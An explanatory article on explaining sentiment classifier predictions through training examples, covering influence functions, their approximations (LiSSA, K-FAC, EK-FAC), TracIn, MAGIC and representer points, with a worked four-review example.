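# Explaining a sentiment classifier by its training examples

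## What can a classifier's training examples explain?

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a piece of text, such as a sentence from a film review, as positive or negative. It learns to do this from sentences that people have already labelled, and it stores what it learns as a large set of numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. Example-based explanation is one way to make its predictions understandable. It shows the reader examples, here mostly sentences from the classifier's training data, with their labels.

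Suppose a classifier labels the sentence "This could have been a brilliant film" positive with 90% confidence. Most people would read it as a complaint, so a user asks why the classifier called it positive.

One possible explanation is word highlighting, also called a saliency map, which scores each word of the input by its effect on the prediction. Here "brilliant" would probably be highlighted most strongly. Another is a list of training sentences that influenced the prediction. "A brilliant, big-hearted comedy" and "Brilliant from the first scene to the last", both labelled positive, pushed the classifier towards its output, while "It should have been a great thriller", labelled negative, pushed against it. Highlighting locates the problem in the input, and the training sentences suggest that it arose because the data contained "brilliant" mostly as plain praise, and perhaps few sentences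 in which the grammar reverses the praise.

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, open with a real case of this sort, a sentence that their classifier got wrong, and explain it in each way. They object that highlighting shows which words mattered "but not why". They concede that this objection is weaker for sentiment than for tasks that need more reasoning, since one or two words often settle whether a review is favourable. That seems right for easy sentences but less clearly right for hard ones. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, noted that accuracy on single sentences had not passed 80% for several years, and that classifiers that ignored word order, as most then did, could not handle difficult cases of negation.

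### How the classifier learns

A training set is a collection of texts, each with a label. The classifier's parameters are the numbers that determine its output for any text. The loss measures how bad an output is. For a training sentence labelled positive, the loss is close to zero when the classifier gives "positive" a probability close to 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Training changes the parameters to reduce the average loss over the training set. The training program computes a gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss would rise as each parameter increased. It then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times.

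Each training sentence has its own gradient and so affects the final parameters, which is why it makes sense to ask which sentences are responsible for a prediction. The question is hard to answer because thousands of sentences affect the same parameters.

A neural network processes a text in layers. The layers before the last turn the text into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, called its representation. The final layer computes its output from the representation alone, so two sentences with nearly the same representation get nearly the same output, however different their wording.

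Most classifiers in this literature start from a pretrained language model. BERT, which Google released in 2018, was pretrained to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles, without any sentiment labels. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller labelled set. Han and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Base on 10,000 labelled film-review sentences. They kept the first 8 of its 12 layers fixed and adjusted only the rest, and the resulting classifier labelled 89.6% of 872 unseen sentences correctly. In such studies, "training examples" refers to the labelled sentences used for fine-tuning and excludes the pretraining text.

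### The review collections

The same few collections of reviews come up often. Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, introduced the set now known as Rotten Tomatoes, or MR, while working on a method to infer star ratings. It holds 10,662 sentences from the review site of that name, half positive and half negative. Each sentence's label reflects the writer's overall opinion of the film, taken from the longer review that contains the sentence.

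Socher and colleagues relabelled these sentences. A parser split some of the snippets, giving 11,855 sentences, and then broke the sentences into 215,154 phrases. Three people rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. SST-2 is the version of this collection with only two labels, positive and negative.

The same sentence can have labels that mean different things in different datasets. In Rotten Tomatoes the label records what the critic thought of the film, and in SST-2 it records the sentiment that other readers saw in the words. Socher and colleagues found that many sentences could be considered neutral when read in isolation. A user who sees such a sentence in an explanation, with the Rotten Tomatoes label "positive", may wrongly suspect a labelling error.

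IMDb, the third common collection, contains whole reviews from the film database, often several paragraphs long. These reviews are harder to use as explanations because only a small part of a long review may be relevant to the prediction.

### Two meanings of "positive"

From here on, "positive" and "negative" refer only to the sentiment label, though in papers on influence a "positive example" can also mean a training example with a score above zero, whatever its label. A supporting example is a training example whose removal, followed by retraining, would make the classifier less confident in the prediction being explained. An opposing example is one whose removal would make it more confident. The size of the change is the leave-one-out effect. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) lists "proponents", "helpful" and "excitatory" as other terms for supporting examples, and "opponents",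 "harmful" and "inhibitory" for opposing ones.

A training example can count against a prediction even when its label matches that prediction. For instance, a positive review in the training set can make a sentiment classifier less confident that another review is positive. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) reports a similar case with a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. One training image of a 7 made the classifier less confident that a test image of a 7 was a 7, because the two images were too different for the shared label to help.

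The scores also need careful reading because their sign convention varies. Koh and Liang's basic score is positive when giving a training example more weight raises the loss on the test item, meaning the example is harmful. Han and colleagues flip the sign. They also compute the loss against the label the classifier output, whereas Koh and Liang use the correct label. The choice of label makes no difference when the classifier is right. For the "brilliant film" sentence, which the classifier got wrong, it reverses which examples count as helpful or harmful, because an example that pushes the classifier towards the correct label, negative, pushes it away from the prediction the user asked about.

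### Causes, neighbours and typical cases

If the software explains a prediction by showing a single training example, such as "A brilliant, big-hearted comedy (positive)", the user cannot tell from the example alone why it was chosen. Removing it from the training data may change the prediction, or its representation may be the closest to that of the input. It may also be a representative positive review, in which case the software could show it for quite different inputs. *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), calls these influential instances, similar examples and prototypes, respectively.

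Only an influential example is claimed to have affected the prediction. A close neighbour may have had almost no effect, and Koh and Liang's analysis shows why. If the classifier already fits a training sentence with very little loss, that sentence has little effect on the parameters. Other sentences may also keep the parameters nearly unchanged when it is removed. For example, if the training set contains forty near-copies of "A brilliant comedy", removing the nearest one would barely change the prediction, because the other thirty-nine remain. An odd or mislabelled sentence, by contrast, tends to have a high loss and can have a large effect on predictions for texts that hardly resemble it.

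Poché and colleagues point out that a person may not see why a model treats two examples as similar. Shown two red, round objects, a person may settle on the colour when the model's output depended on the shape. Two review sentences can share a word, a length, a topic or a turn of phrase, and a user can't tell from the pair alone which of these mattered to the classifier. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, defines a similar example as one that shares features with the input but may have a different prediction, whereas a typical example has the same prediction but may have quite different features. Poché and colleagues note that a similar example that the classifier labels the other way is more likely to confuse a user than to reassure one.

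Prototypes can be even less connected to the classifier. Many methods choose them from the dataset without using the model, so those prototypes describe the data. Prototypes explain the classifier only if the method selects them using the model's representations or outputs, or if the classifier itself labels new texts by comparing them with stored prototypes.

### Where the idea came from

The earliest approach was to search for neighbours. *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods* (Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues, 1999) used a trained model to measure distance and find the training cases most similar to the one being explained. The method was intended for doctors, who are used to reasoning from past patients. According to *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019), a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia, and the explanation was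 the past patient whose values in the network's hidden layer (the representation, in the terms used here) were nearest to those of the new patient. The 1999 paper reported no trials with users. A South Korean group developed a similar method at about the same time, using weighted input features instead of hidden values. Keane and Kenny found that later authors mostly overlooked that work, and that fewer than five of the papers they examined had tested the idea properly on people.

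The causal version reached machine learning in 2017, when Koh and Liang asked how a prediction would change if one training point had been left out. Retraining the model once for every point would take an enormous amount of compute, so they used the influence function, a formula from 1970s statistics that uses gradients and curvature to estimate the effect of leaving a point out without retraining. Han and colleagues applied the method to BERT in 2020. Researchers now use the term "training data attribution" for any method that scores each training example by its effect on a model's behaviour.

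### What a user may want to know

People ask other questions about a classifier besides "Why?" Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM and compiled a bank of user questions, starting from the explanation methods then available and earlier lists of questions about software. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, match nine categories of question to techniques that could answer them. Five questions matter most here for a sentiment classifier.

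| Question | What examples could offer | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Why this prediction? | Supporting examples; similar sentences with the same output | Which part of each example mattered |
| Why not the other label? | Opposing examples; typical or nearby sentences with the other label | Why these weighed less |
| What does the classifier do in general? | Prototypes with their predicted labels; examples that influence many predictions | The rule behind the cases |
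| What would change the output? | Training examples whose removal would change it; a close sentence with the other output | Which edit to this sentence would suffice |
| What is wrong with the data? | Mislabelled or odd sentences with large effects | What the data lacks |

Both mappings use examples in the first two rows. Liao and Varshney suggest similar cases with the same predicted outcome for "why", and prototypical cases of the alternative outcome for "why not". For the general question, they propose representative examples that together cover the range of inputs.

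"What would change the output?" can mean two things. A critic might want to know which words to alter. A training set is a poor resource for this because the ideal example would differ from the input by a word or two and get the opposite prediction, and real sentences are rarely that similar. According to earlier work quoted by Poché and colleagues, good natural examples of this kind are hard to find. A developer might want to know which change to the training data would alter the classifier. Influential examples address this question directly, while word highlighting does not address it at all.

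Liao and Varshney answer questions about data with documentation of where the data came from, how much there is, and whom it covers. An influence score might identify the one mislabeled sarcastic review, which such documentation will not do. Koh and Liang listed detecting dataset errors among the uses of their method. People who can edit the training set are best placed to act on such a finding. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues interviewed ten people who work with machine learning in fields such as health care and human resources, then surveyed 31 model developers. They found that developers were the main users of training data attribution and generally preferred to see the effect of a group of examples rather than a single one. The samples were small, and the interviewees came from the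 researchers' own network, but the preference makes sense. A developer who wants to fix the "brilliant film" error would learn more from the combined effect of all the "could have been" sentences than from any one of them. If the training set contains no such sentences, no list of its examples can include them, and the developer has to notice the gap unaided.

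## How is the influence of one training review on one prediction calculated?

To calculate the exact leave-one-out effect of a training review z, a developer retrains the classifier on all the other training reviews and subtracts the old output for the test sentence from the new one. The output can be the score, the confidence or the loss, but researchers mostly use the loss.

One extra training run is enough to measure the effect of z on any number of test sentences, but measuring the effect of every training review takes n extra runs. For the 10,000 sentences that Han and colleagues used, BERT would have to be fine-tuned 10,000 times. At ten minutes a run, this would take about ten weeks on one GPU (the graphics processor usually used to train neural networks).

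Even one run per review would be too few. Fine-tuning takes the reviews in random order and starts the new final layer from random numbers, so two runs on identical data produce different classifiers. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) notes that researchers commonly average about five runs for each altered training set. For BERT on a question-answering task, it estimates that the variance between runs on the same data was 0.19 times the variance from training on different random subsets of the data. Leaving out a single review changes the data far less, so the variance between runs would presumably be much larger relative to the variance from that change.

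### From a small change of weight to a removal

The influence function avoids retraining by starting from a much smaller change than deletion. Write L(z, θ) for the loss on review z when the parameters are θ, and R(θ) for the average loss over the training set. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes R(θ) smallest. Now give one review a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

R(θ) + ε · L(z, θ)

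With ε = 0 this is ordinary training. With ε = −1/n, the added term cancels z's share of the average, which amounts to removing z.

At the lowest point of a smooth surface the slope is zero in every direction, so the gradient of this sum must be zero at the new best parameters. Suppose these lie a small distance Δ from the old ones. Two things have then changed the gradient. The extra weight has added ε · g(z), where g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. The move has added H · Δ, where H is a matrix called the Hessian. Since the gradient was zero before, the two additions must cancel, and so

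Δ = −ε · H⁻¹ · g(z)

For each unit of extra weight, the best parameters move by minus the inverse Hessian times the example's gradient.

The Hessian is a square table with a row and a column for every parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the slope of the training loss for one parameter changes as another parameter moves. A large entry on the diagonal means that the loss rises steeply on both sides of that parameter's best value, so the parameter is hard to shift. A nonzero entry off the diagonal means that when one parameter moves, the best value of another changes too. Multiplying a push on the parameters by the inverse of the Hessian gives the distance they move. Koh and Liang describe the inverse as a measure of the other training points' "resistance" to the removal. A review moves the parameters furthest in directions that the rest of the data constrains only weakly.

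It remains to convert this move into a change in the test loss. For a small move, the change is the gradient of the test loss multiplied by the move, parameter by parameter, and added up. Setting ε to −1/n gives

change in test loss when z is removed ≈ (1/n) · g(test) · H⁻¹ · g(z)

When the test loss measures the error against the label that the classifier predicted, a positive result means that removing z would raise the loss, so z is a supporting example. A negative result marks an opposing example. Han and colleagues and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) use this sign convention, while Koh and Liang use the opposite one.

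The formula makes one approximation even when every assumption holds. It uses the rate of change at ε = 0 to extrapolate linearly to ε = −1/n, although the true relationship may be nonlinear.

### Four reviews, worked through

A classifier with only two weights, one for the word "funny" and one for "dull", illustrates the calculation. Its score for a review is the sum of the weights of the words in it. A score above zero means positive, and one below zero means negative. Training minimises half the sum of the squared differences between scores and labels, plus half the sum of the squared weights, a penalty that keeps the weights small.

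The training set has four reviews, each labeled +1 (positive) or −1 (negative). The last two columns describe the trained classifier.

| Review | Words | Label | Score | Gradient (funny, dull) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | funny | +1 | 5/11 | (−6/11, 0) |
| B | funny | +1 | 5/11 | (−6/11, 0) |
| C | dull | −1 | −9/11 | (0, 2/11) |
| D | funny, dull | −1 | −4/11 | (7/11, 7/11) |

To find the best weights, set the slope of the objective to zero for each word:

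4 · w(funny) + w(dull) = 1

w(funny) + 3 · w(dull) = −2

The 4 is the number of reviews containing "funny" plus 1 from the penalty, and the 3 is the same sum for "dull". The other coefficients are 1 because one review, D, contains both words. The right-hand sides are the sums of the labels of the reviews containing each word. The solution is w(funny) = 5/11 and w(dull) = −9/11. A test review consisting of the word "funny" therefore scores 5/11, or 0.455, and the classifier labels it positive.

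The coefficients on the left also form the Hessian, with rows (4, 1) and (1, 3). Its inverse has rows (3/11, −1/11) and (−1/11, 4/11). For squared error, a review's gradient is its score minus its label for each word it contains, and 0 for every other word. Review A has a score of 5/11 and a label of 1, so its gradient is −6/11 for "funny" and 0 for "dull".

This objective adds up the errors without averaging them, so each review has a weight of 1 and removing it means ε = −1. The weights then move by H⁻¹ · g(z). The score of the test review is just the weight of "funny", so only the first row of the inverse matters:

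- Removing A: 3/11 × (−6/11) = −18/121 = −0.149
- Removing C: −1/11 × 2/11 = −2/121 = −0.017
- Removing D: 3/11 × 7/11 − 1/11 × 7/11 = 14/121 = +0.116

With so few reviews, exact retraining is easy too: drop a review, write out the two equations again and solve them.

| Review removed | Estimated change in score | Exact change in score | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (or B) | −0.149 | −0.205 | 0.250 |
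| C | −0.017 | −0.026 | 0.429 |
| D | +0.116 | +0.212 | 0.667 |

These are changes in the score, not the loss, so a minus sign here marks a supporting example. A and B support the positive prediction, as expected, and D opposes it. C also supports it slightly, even though C is a negative review and shares no words with the test review.

C affects the weight of "funny" through D, which contains both words and has a negative label. To fit that label, the classifier can lower the weight of "funny", the weight of "dull", or both. C is evidence that "dull" is a negative word, so with C in the training set, "dull" takes a strongly negative weight. That accounts for more of D's label and leaves less reason to lower "funny". The first of the two equations can be rearranged as w(funny) = (1 − w(dull)) / 4, so the lower the weight of "dull", the higher the weight of "funny". Removing C raises the weight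 of "dull" from −0.818 to −0.714 and lowers the weight of "funny" from 0.455 to 0.429.

If D were not in the training set, the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian would be zero and C would have no effect on the test review. Multiplying the gradients directly, without the Hessian, also gives C an effect of zero. Koh and Liang found something similar with a classifier that told dogs from fish. Some of the training images that most helped it recognise a fish were photographs of dogs that were very different from that fish in the network's representation. In the review example, a person can trace the chain from C through D to the prediction. A neural network trained on thousands of reviews may have thousands of such chains, each contributing a little, and someone who saw only C in an explanation could hardly guess why it was there.

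### Why the estimates are too small

All three estimates understate the exact effects. A is also the most influential review by these estimates, whereas retraining shows that D is slightly more influential. The formula uses the Hessian of the full training set, but removing a review also removes its contribution to the Hessian. Removing D, for example, lowers the entry for "funny" from 4 to 3, so the weight changes more than the full Hessian implies.

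Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) correct for this in *Rescaled Influence Functions* by dividing each estimate by 1 − h, where h is the review's leverage, the fraction of the resistance in the review's own direction that comes from the review itself. In the example, h is 3/11 for A, 4/11 for C and 5/11 for D. For A, dividing −0.149 by 8/11 gives −0.205, the exact value. The corrected figures for C and D are also exact, because the curvature of squared error is the same whatever the weights are. For other losses, the correction is approximate.

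A review usually has much higher leverage in a training set of four than in one of 10,000, because leverage depends on the number of reviews relative to the number of parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the ordinary and rescaled estimates on a sentiment classifier for IMDb reviews, which used fixed BERT representations of 512 numbers and reached 87.7% accuracy. The two estimates were similar when there were many more reviews than dimensions. As they cut the number of reviews, the ordinary estimates became too small, while the rescaled ones stayed accurate.

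### What changes for BERT

The derivation assumes that the training loss is shaped like a bowl and that training has reached the bottom. Both assumptions hold for the four-review classifier, but neither holds for BERT. BERT's loss is non-convex, with many valleys, and it curves downwards in some directions. It is flat in others, because different parameter settings fit the training data equally well. Without the penalty, the small classifier would also have a flat direction if it had a third weight, for "moving", a word that none of the reviews contains. Every value of that weight would fit the reviews equally well, so its row of the Hessian would be all zeros and the Hessian would have no inverse.

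The usual fix is damping, which means adding a small constant to every diagonal entry of the Hessian. In the four-review example, the penalty on squared weights had the same effect, adding 1 to each diagonal entry, but that penalty was part of the training objective. Damping is usually added after training, in the influence calculation, so the formula describes a slightly different objective from the one used to train the classifier. Koh and Liang added 0.01 for a digit-recognition network that had still not converged after 500,000 training steps.

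Early stopping causes a separate problem, because the derivation requires a gradient of zero and people often stop fine-tuning before the training loss reaches its minimum. Han and colleagues, relying on Koh and Liang's analysis, argue that the estimate may still equal the true influence plus an offset that is the same for every training example, which would not change the ranking. They also standardise the scores for each test sentence by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which would remove the offset. But a score of zero then means average influence instead of no influence. If most examples mildly support a prediction, one that supports it less than average gets a negative score and looks like an opposing example.

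With these repairs, the formula estimates a slightly different quantity. An online explainer, *Influence functions*, describes a finding by Juhan Bae and colleagues that estimates for neural networks often match leave-one-out retraining poorly. The estimates are closer to the effect of removing an example while keeping the parameters and predictions near those of the trained model. A reader objected that someone who wants to interpret a model cares about retraining from scratch. The explainer's author replied that the local version is still informative, but conceded that it misses data that mattered only at some turning point earlier in training. This omission probably matters less for a fine-tuned sentiment classifier, which trains briefly from a pretrained starting point, than for a language model trained from scratch.

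### Avoiding the full Hessian

BERT's Hessian is also too large to write down. Even the four layers that Han and colleagues fine-tuned have roughly 28 million parameters, so their Hessian would have about 800 trillion entries. The other eight layers stayed frozen during fine-tuning, so this smaller Hessian still covers every parameter that the labelled sentences could change. Freezing all the layers below the output layer, as in the IMDb classifier above, makes the training problem convex, so the original derivation applies, but the classifier then can't adapt BERT's representations to film reviews.

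The formula uses the inverse Hessian only in the product s = H⁻¹ · g(test), so Koh and Liang can compute s without building the Hessian. Their program multiplies the Hessian by given vectors directly, and each multiplication takes about as long as computing a gradient. Once the program has s for a test sentence, it finds the influence of each training review with one more multiplication, of s by that review's gradient.

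To approximate s, both papers used a sampling method called LiSSA. It is similar to computing 1/h without division by starting with s = 1 and repeatedly replacing s with 1 + (1 − h) · s. For h = 0.5, this gives 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, approaching 2. LiSSA uses the Hessian in place of h and the test gradient in place of the leading 1. It estimates the Hessian at each step from one randomly chosen training example, and it averages the results of several repetitions to reduce noise. With a simple digit classifier and 55,000 training images, Koh and Liang got accurate results from ten repetitions of 5,000 steps. A single repetition was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

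Even with LiSSA, frozen layers and a reduced training set, Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, to score 10,000 training sentences for one test sentence. At that rate, the 50 test sentences in their study would take more than eight hours, and all 872 sentences in the SST-2 development set would take about six days.

### What has become feasible since

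LiSSA repeats its calculation for every test sentence. Newer methods do most of the computation once, by fitting an approximate Hessian to the training set, and can also store a compressed gradient for every training example. A new test sentence then needs only its own gradient and some quick multiplications. *LoRIF* (2026) explains that keeping more of each gradient gives better scores but takes more storage and more time to read back.

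Sindlinger and colleagues compare the main ways of approximating the Hessian for language models.

| Method | What takes the place of the Hessian | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| GradSim | Nothing: the program compares gradients directly | None |
| TrackStar | A matrix of average products between entries of the compressed gradients | One pass over the training data |
| K-FAC | Two small matrices for each layer | One pass |
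| EK-FAC | The K-FAC matrices with corrected scaling | Two passes |

The gradient of a layer's weights is a product of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its output. K-FAC treats these two as statistically independent and ignores links between layers, so for each layer it can store one matrix for the inputs and one for the output gradients. In BERT-Base, a layer that turns 768 numbers into 3,072 has about 2.4 million weights. Its full block of the Hessian would have about 5.6 trillion entries, while the two K-FAC matrices have about 10 million in total. K-FAC also replaces the true Hessian with a related matrix that has no negative curvature. This removes one of the difficulties with non-convex losses, but the flat directions still need damping.

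EK-FAC adds a correction to K-FAC, but the two methods produced almost the same rankings in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests on a GPT-2 model, with correlations of 0.97 or more. The rankings depended more on how the program applied the approximation. A common shortcut compresses the test gradients so that many test items can share one pass over the training data, and its rankings correlated with the others at only 0.20 to 0.75. That comparison used just 16 pairs of test sentences for each grammatical phenomenon, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

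Speeds now look much higher than in 2020. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, timed their software library on four H200 GPUs, which are data-centre chips. With EK-FAC, it scored 337 training sequences a second for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, or 10,000 in about half a minute, including the time to fit the Hessian approximation. For a model with 110 billion parameters, the rate was 5.6 a second, or 10,000 in about half an hour. The hardware is far more powerful than Han and colleagues' single card, so the speedup isn't all due to the software. But each sequence was 512 tokens (word pieces) long, many times the length of a typical SST-2 sentence, and even the smallest model was several times the size of BERT-Base.

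A developer without such hardware can work with smaller gradients. In *Bergson*, another open-source library, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) suggest fine-tuning a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters that trains while the original weights stay fixed. Gradients for the adapter alone are orders of magnitude smaller than those for the whole model. This is similar to Han and colleagues' frozen layers, except that the adapter can add trainable parameters to every layer of the network.

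### Differentiating through training

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates influence without the Hessian approximation. The result of each training step depends on the parameters before it and on the weights of the reviews in that batch. The method works backwards from the test loss through every step, adding up how much the loss would change if each review had slightly more weight. Each review's total is its exact influence function for that training run, even if the loss is not convex or training did not reach a minimum.

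"Exact" here refers to the rate of change. In the four-review example, the exact influence-function estimate for A is −0.149, but the effect of removing A is −0.205. The method also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in a review's weight must not sharply change the gradient with respect to the weights. Many standard training routines don't meet this requirement. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred ordinary training steps first was enough to fix the problem, but the calculation then leaves out the influence of the data in those steps.

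They also fix the random starting point and the order of the data, so the scores describe one particular run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) cautions that rankings of the training data may not carry over to a run with a different random seed. Scores from one run suit a user who asks why this classifier called this sentence positive, but a developer who plans to clean the data and retrain would do better to average the scores over several runs.

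MAGIC needs as much computation as three to five training runs for each test sentence. For a small image classifier, this took about 15 minutes on one A100 GPU, and EK-FAC took at least 20 times as long to explain a single prediction. But MAGIC's computation grows in proportion to the number of predictions, while EK-FAC's hardly grows. Explaining all 872 SST-2 development sentences with MAGIC would take as much computation as 2,600 to 4,400 training runs. MAGIC therefore suits a developer investigating one strange error, while stored gradients are more practical for a website that has to explain every prediction it shows.

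Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) narrowed this gap in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can start from a weighted mixture of many test losses and return the same mixture of their influence scores. Their two algorithms choose a limited number of mixtures and use the results to reconstruct approximate scores for every test item. For the same number of backward passes, these scores were better than those of the alternatives they tried, both on a small image classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters, slightly fewer than BERT-Base has. The reconstruction should be most accurate when many predictions depend on the same training examples, which seems likely for short film reviews because the same few dozen words of praise and complaint recur in them.

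## What other ways are there to choose the examples?

The Hessian accounts for most of the computation in the influence function, and several methods that need less computation leave it out. Each measures the closeness of a training review z to the test review in a different way.

| Method | Score of training review z |
|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | g(test) · g(z) |
| Gradient cosine | g(test) · g(z) / (‖g(test)‖ ‖g(z)‖) |
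| TracIn | η · g(test) · g(z), calculated at each saved checkpoint and added up |
| Representer points | α(z) · f(z) · f(test) |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean | −‖f(z) − f(test)‖ |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine | f(z) · f(test) / (‖f(z)‖ ‖f(test)‖) |
| Nearest neighbours, dot product | f(z) · f(test) |

Here g is the gradient of the loss, f is the representation that the final layer receives, η is the training step size, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The weight α(z) is explained below. The test gradient uses the classifier's predicted label, so a positive gradient score suggests a supporting example.

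### Comparing gradients

The gradient dot product describes the effect of a single training step. A step of size η on review z moves the parameters by −η · g(z), which changes the test loss by about −η · g(test) · g(z). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, explains that a step on z would therefore reduce the test loss if the product is positive and raise it if the product is negative. The product estimates the effect of training a little more on z, whereas the influence function estimates the effect of training without z from the start.

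In the four-review example, the gradient of the test review "funny" is (−6/11, 0). Its product with the gradient of A or B is 36/121, or 0.298, and its product with the gradient of D is −42/121, or −0.347. C again scores zero, because it affects the prediction only through D and each product involves only the test review and one training review.

Dot products also grow with the length of the training gradient. A review that the classifier fits badly, perhaps because someone mislabelled it, has a long gradient and can rank first for many unrelated inputs. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) found that the influence function and the gradient dot product kept selecting the same few images with extreme gradients for an image classifier, whatever the class of the test image. The gradient cosine avoids this by dividing by the gradients' lengths.

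The same researchers tested how often the top-ranked training example belongs to the class that the model predicted, using six datasets of images, short texts and tables. On average, it did in 99.6% of cases with the gradient cosine, 70.1% with the gradient dot product and 37.2% with the influence function. Dividing out the lengths in the influence function raised its rate to 77.9%.

The near-perfect result follows partly from how the gradient cosine is defined. Hanawa and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier, it is the product of two cosines, one between the errors on the two texts and one between their representations. With only two labels, the first is 1 when the labels match and −1 when they differ. So if a developer uses only the gradients of a sentiment classifier's final layer, the top example will normally be the nearest neighbour that has the predicted label. That example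 is a plausible explanation, but its ranking is not evidence that it caused the prediction. The influence function's low rate is not necessarily a fault, since an odd review with a long gradient may have changed the classifier a great deal.

### Adding up the steps of training

A review that the classifier learned to fit early has a small gradient by the end of training, and the final parameters no longer show how much it contributed. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduces TracIn, a method that measures influence over the whole course of training. In the ideal version, the program measures the test loss before and after every step on review z and adds up the reductions to get z's score. If each step uses a single review, the scores of all the training reviews add up exactly to the total fall in the test loss.

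This version is impractical because the developer would have to know the test review before training began. Real training steps also use batches of reviews, and there is no obvious way to divide a change in loss among the reviews in a batch. TracIn avoids both problems by replacing each measured reduction with the product η · g(test) · g(z). In practice, the program calculates the product only at checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training, and treats each review as if it had been used once between consecutive checkpoints.

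The first approximation seems good. For a small digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss at single steps. Using checkpoints is less accurate, and the results depend on which ones are chosen. A checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did, because gradients shrink as the loss levels off. With an image classifier, an early checkpoint was better for finding mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one was better for finding mislabelled trucks. But saving and processing many checkpoints takes a lot of storage and computation, and *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that people often use only the last, which reduces TracIn to the gradient dot product.

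TracIn and removal give different results when the training data contain near-copies. Removing one of forty near-copies of "A brilliant comedy" barely changes the prediction, but TracIn gives each copy a share of the credit. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the copies are clearly influential together. It helps a user who wants to know where the classifier learned its response to "brilliant", but it could mislead a developer deciding whether to delete a particular sentence.

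The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the step-by-step version will almost certainly give two identical reviews different scores, because training reaches them at different times. The checkpoint version gives them the same score, so its scores depend less on one particular run and better reflect what to expect from training in general.

In the four-review example, TracIn gives C a score of zero at every checkpoint because a step on C changes only the weight of "dull", which doesn't occur in the test review. The changed weight alters the size of later steps on D, but TracIn attributes the effect of those steps to D. MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, would trace that effect back to C.

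Garima and colleagues also tried TracIn on text, with a classifier that sorts Wikipedia articles into 14 categories. The classifier correctly labelled an article on Manuel Azaña, a president of Spain, as "office holder". The strongest opposing examples were three articles labelled "artist", about a poet and a pop singer who were both also politicians, and a musician whose father was a politician. The list shows a user where the two categories overlap. However, the researchers first filtered out the training articles that the classifier got wrong, because their large gradients made them strong examples for many different inputs.

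### Dividing the score among the training reviews

Representer points offer a complete account of one number, the classifier's score for the test review. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, start from a network whose final layer has a penalty on squared weights, and assume that training has reached a point where the gradient is zero. At such a point, the pull of the penalty on the final layer's weights W exactly balances the pull of the training examples:

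2λ · W = −(1/n) · (sum over all z of e(z) · f(z))

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, n is the number of training examples, and e(z) is the rate at which the loss on z rises with its score. Dividing by 2λ shows that W is a weighted sum of the training representations, in which z has the weight α(z) = −e(z) / (2λn). The score of the test review is W · f(test), so it is also a sum, with one term for each training review:

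score(test) = sum over all z of α(z) · f(z) · f(test)

A term is large only if the classifier fits z imperfectly and the representation of z overlaps with that of the test review.

The four-review classifier meets these conditions exactly. Its representation of a review is a pair of numbers that record whether "funny" and "dull" occur, and its penalty makes 2λn equal to 1. For squared error, α(z) is then simply the label minus the score, which is 6/11 for A and B, −2/11 for C and −7/11 for D. The test review "funny" shares a word with A, B and D but not with C. The terms are therefore

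6/11 + 6/11 + 0 − 7/11 = 5/11

which is precisely the score of the test review. Removal effects don't add up in this way. If one removes each of the four reviews in turn, the resulting falls in the score, with D's rise counted as negative, come to about 0.22, roughly half of the 0.455 to be explained.

But removing a review does not change the score by the amount of its term, because the other terms change when the classifier trains without it. A's term is 0.545, but removing A lowers the score by only 0.205. B's term rises from 0.545 to 0.750, because B is now the only review supporting the weight of "funny" and the classifier fits it less well. D's term shrinks from −0.636 to −0.500. The new terms add up to 0.250, the score after retraining. C has no term of its own, but removing it still lowers the score, because D's term changes from −0.636 to −0.714, which outweighs a small rise in the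 terms of A and B.

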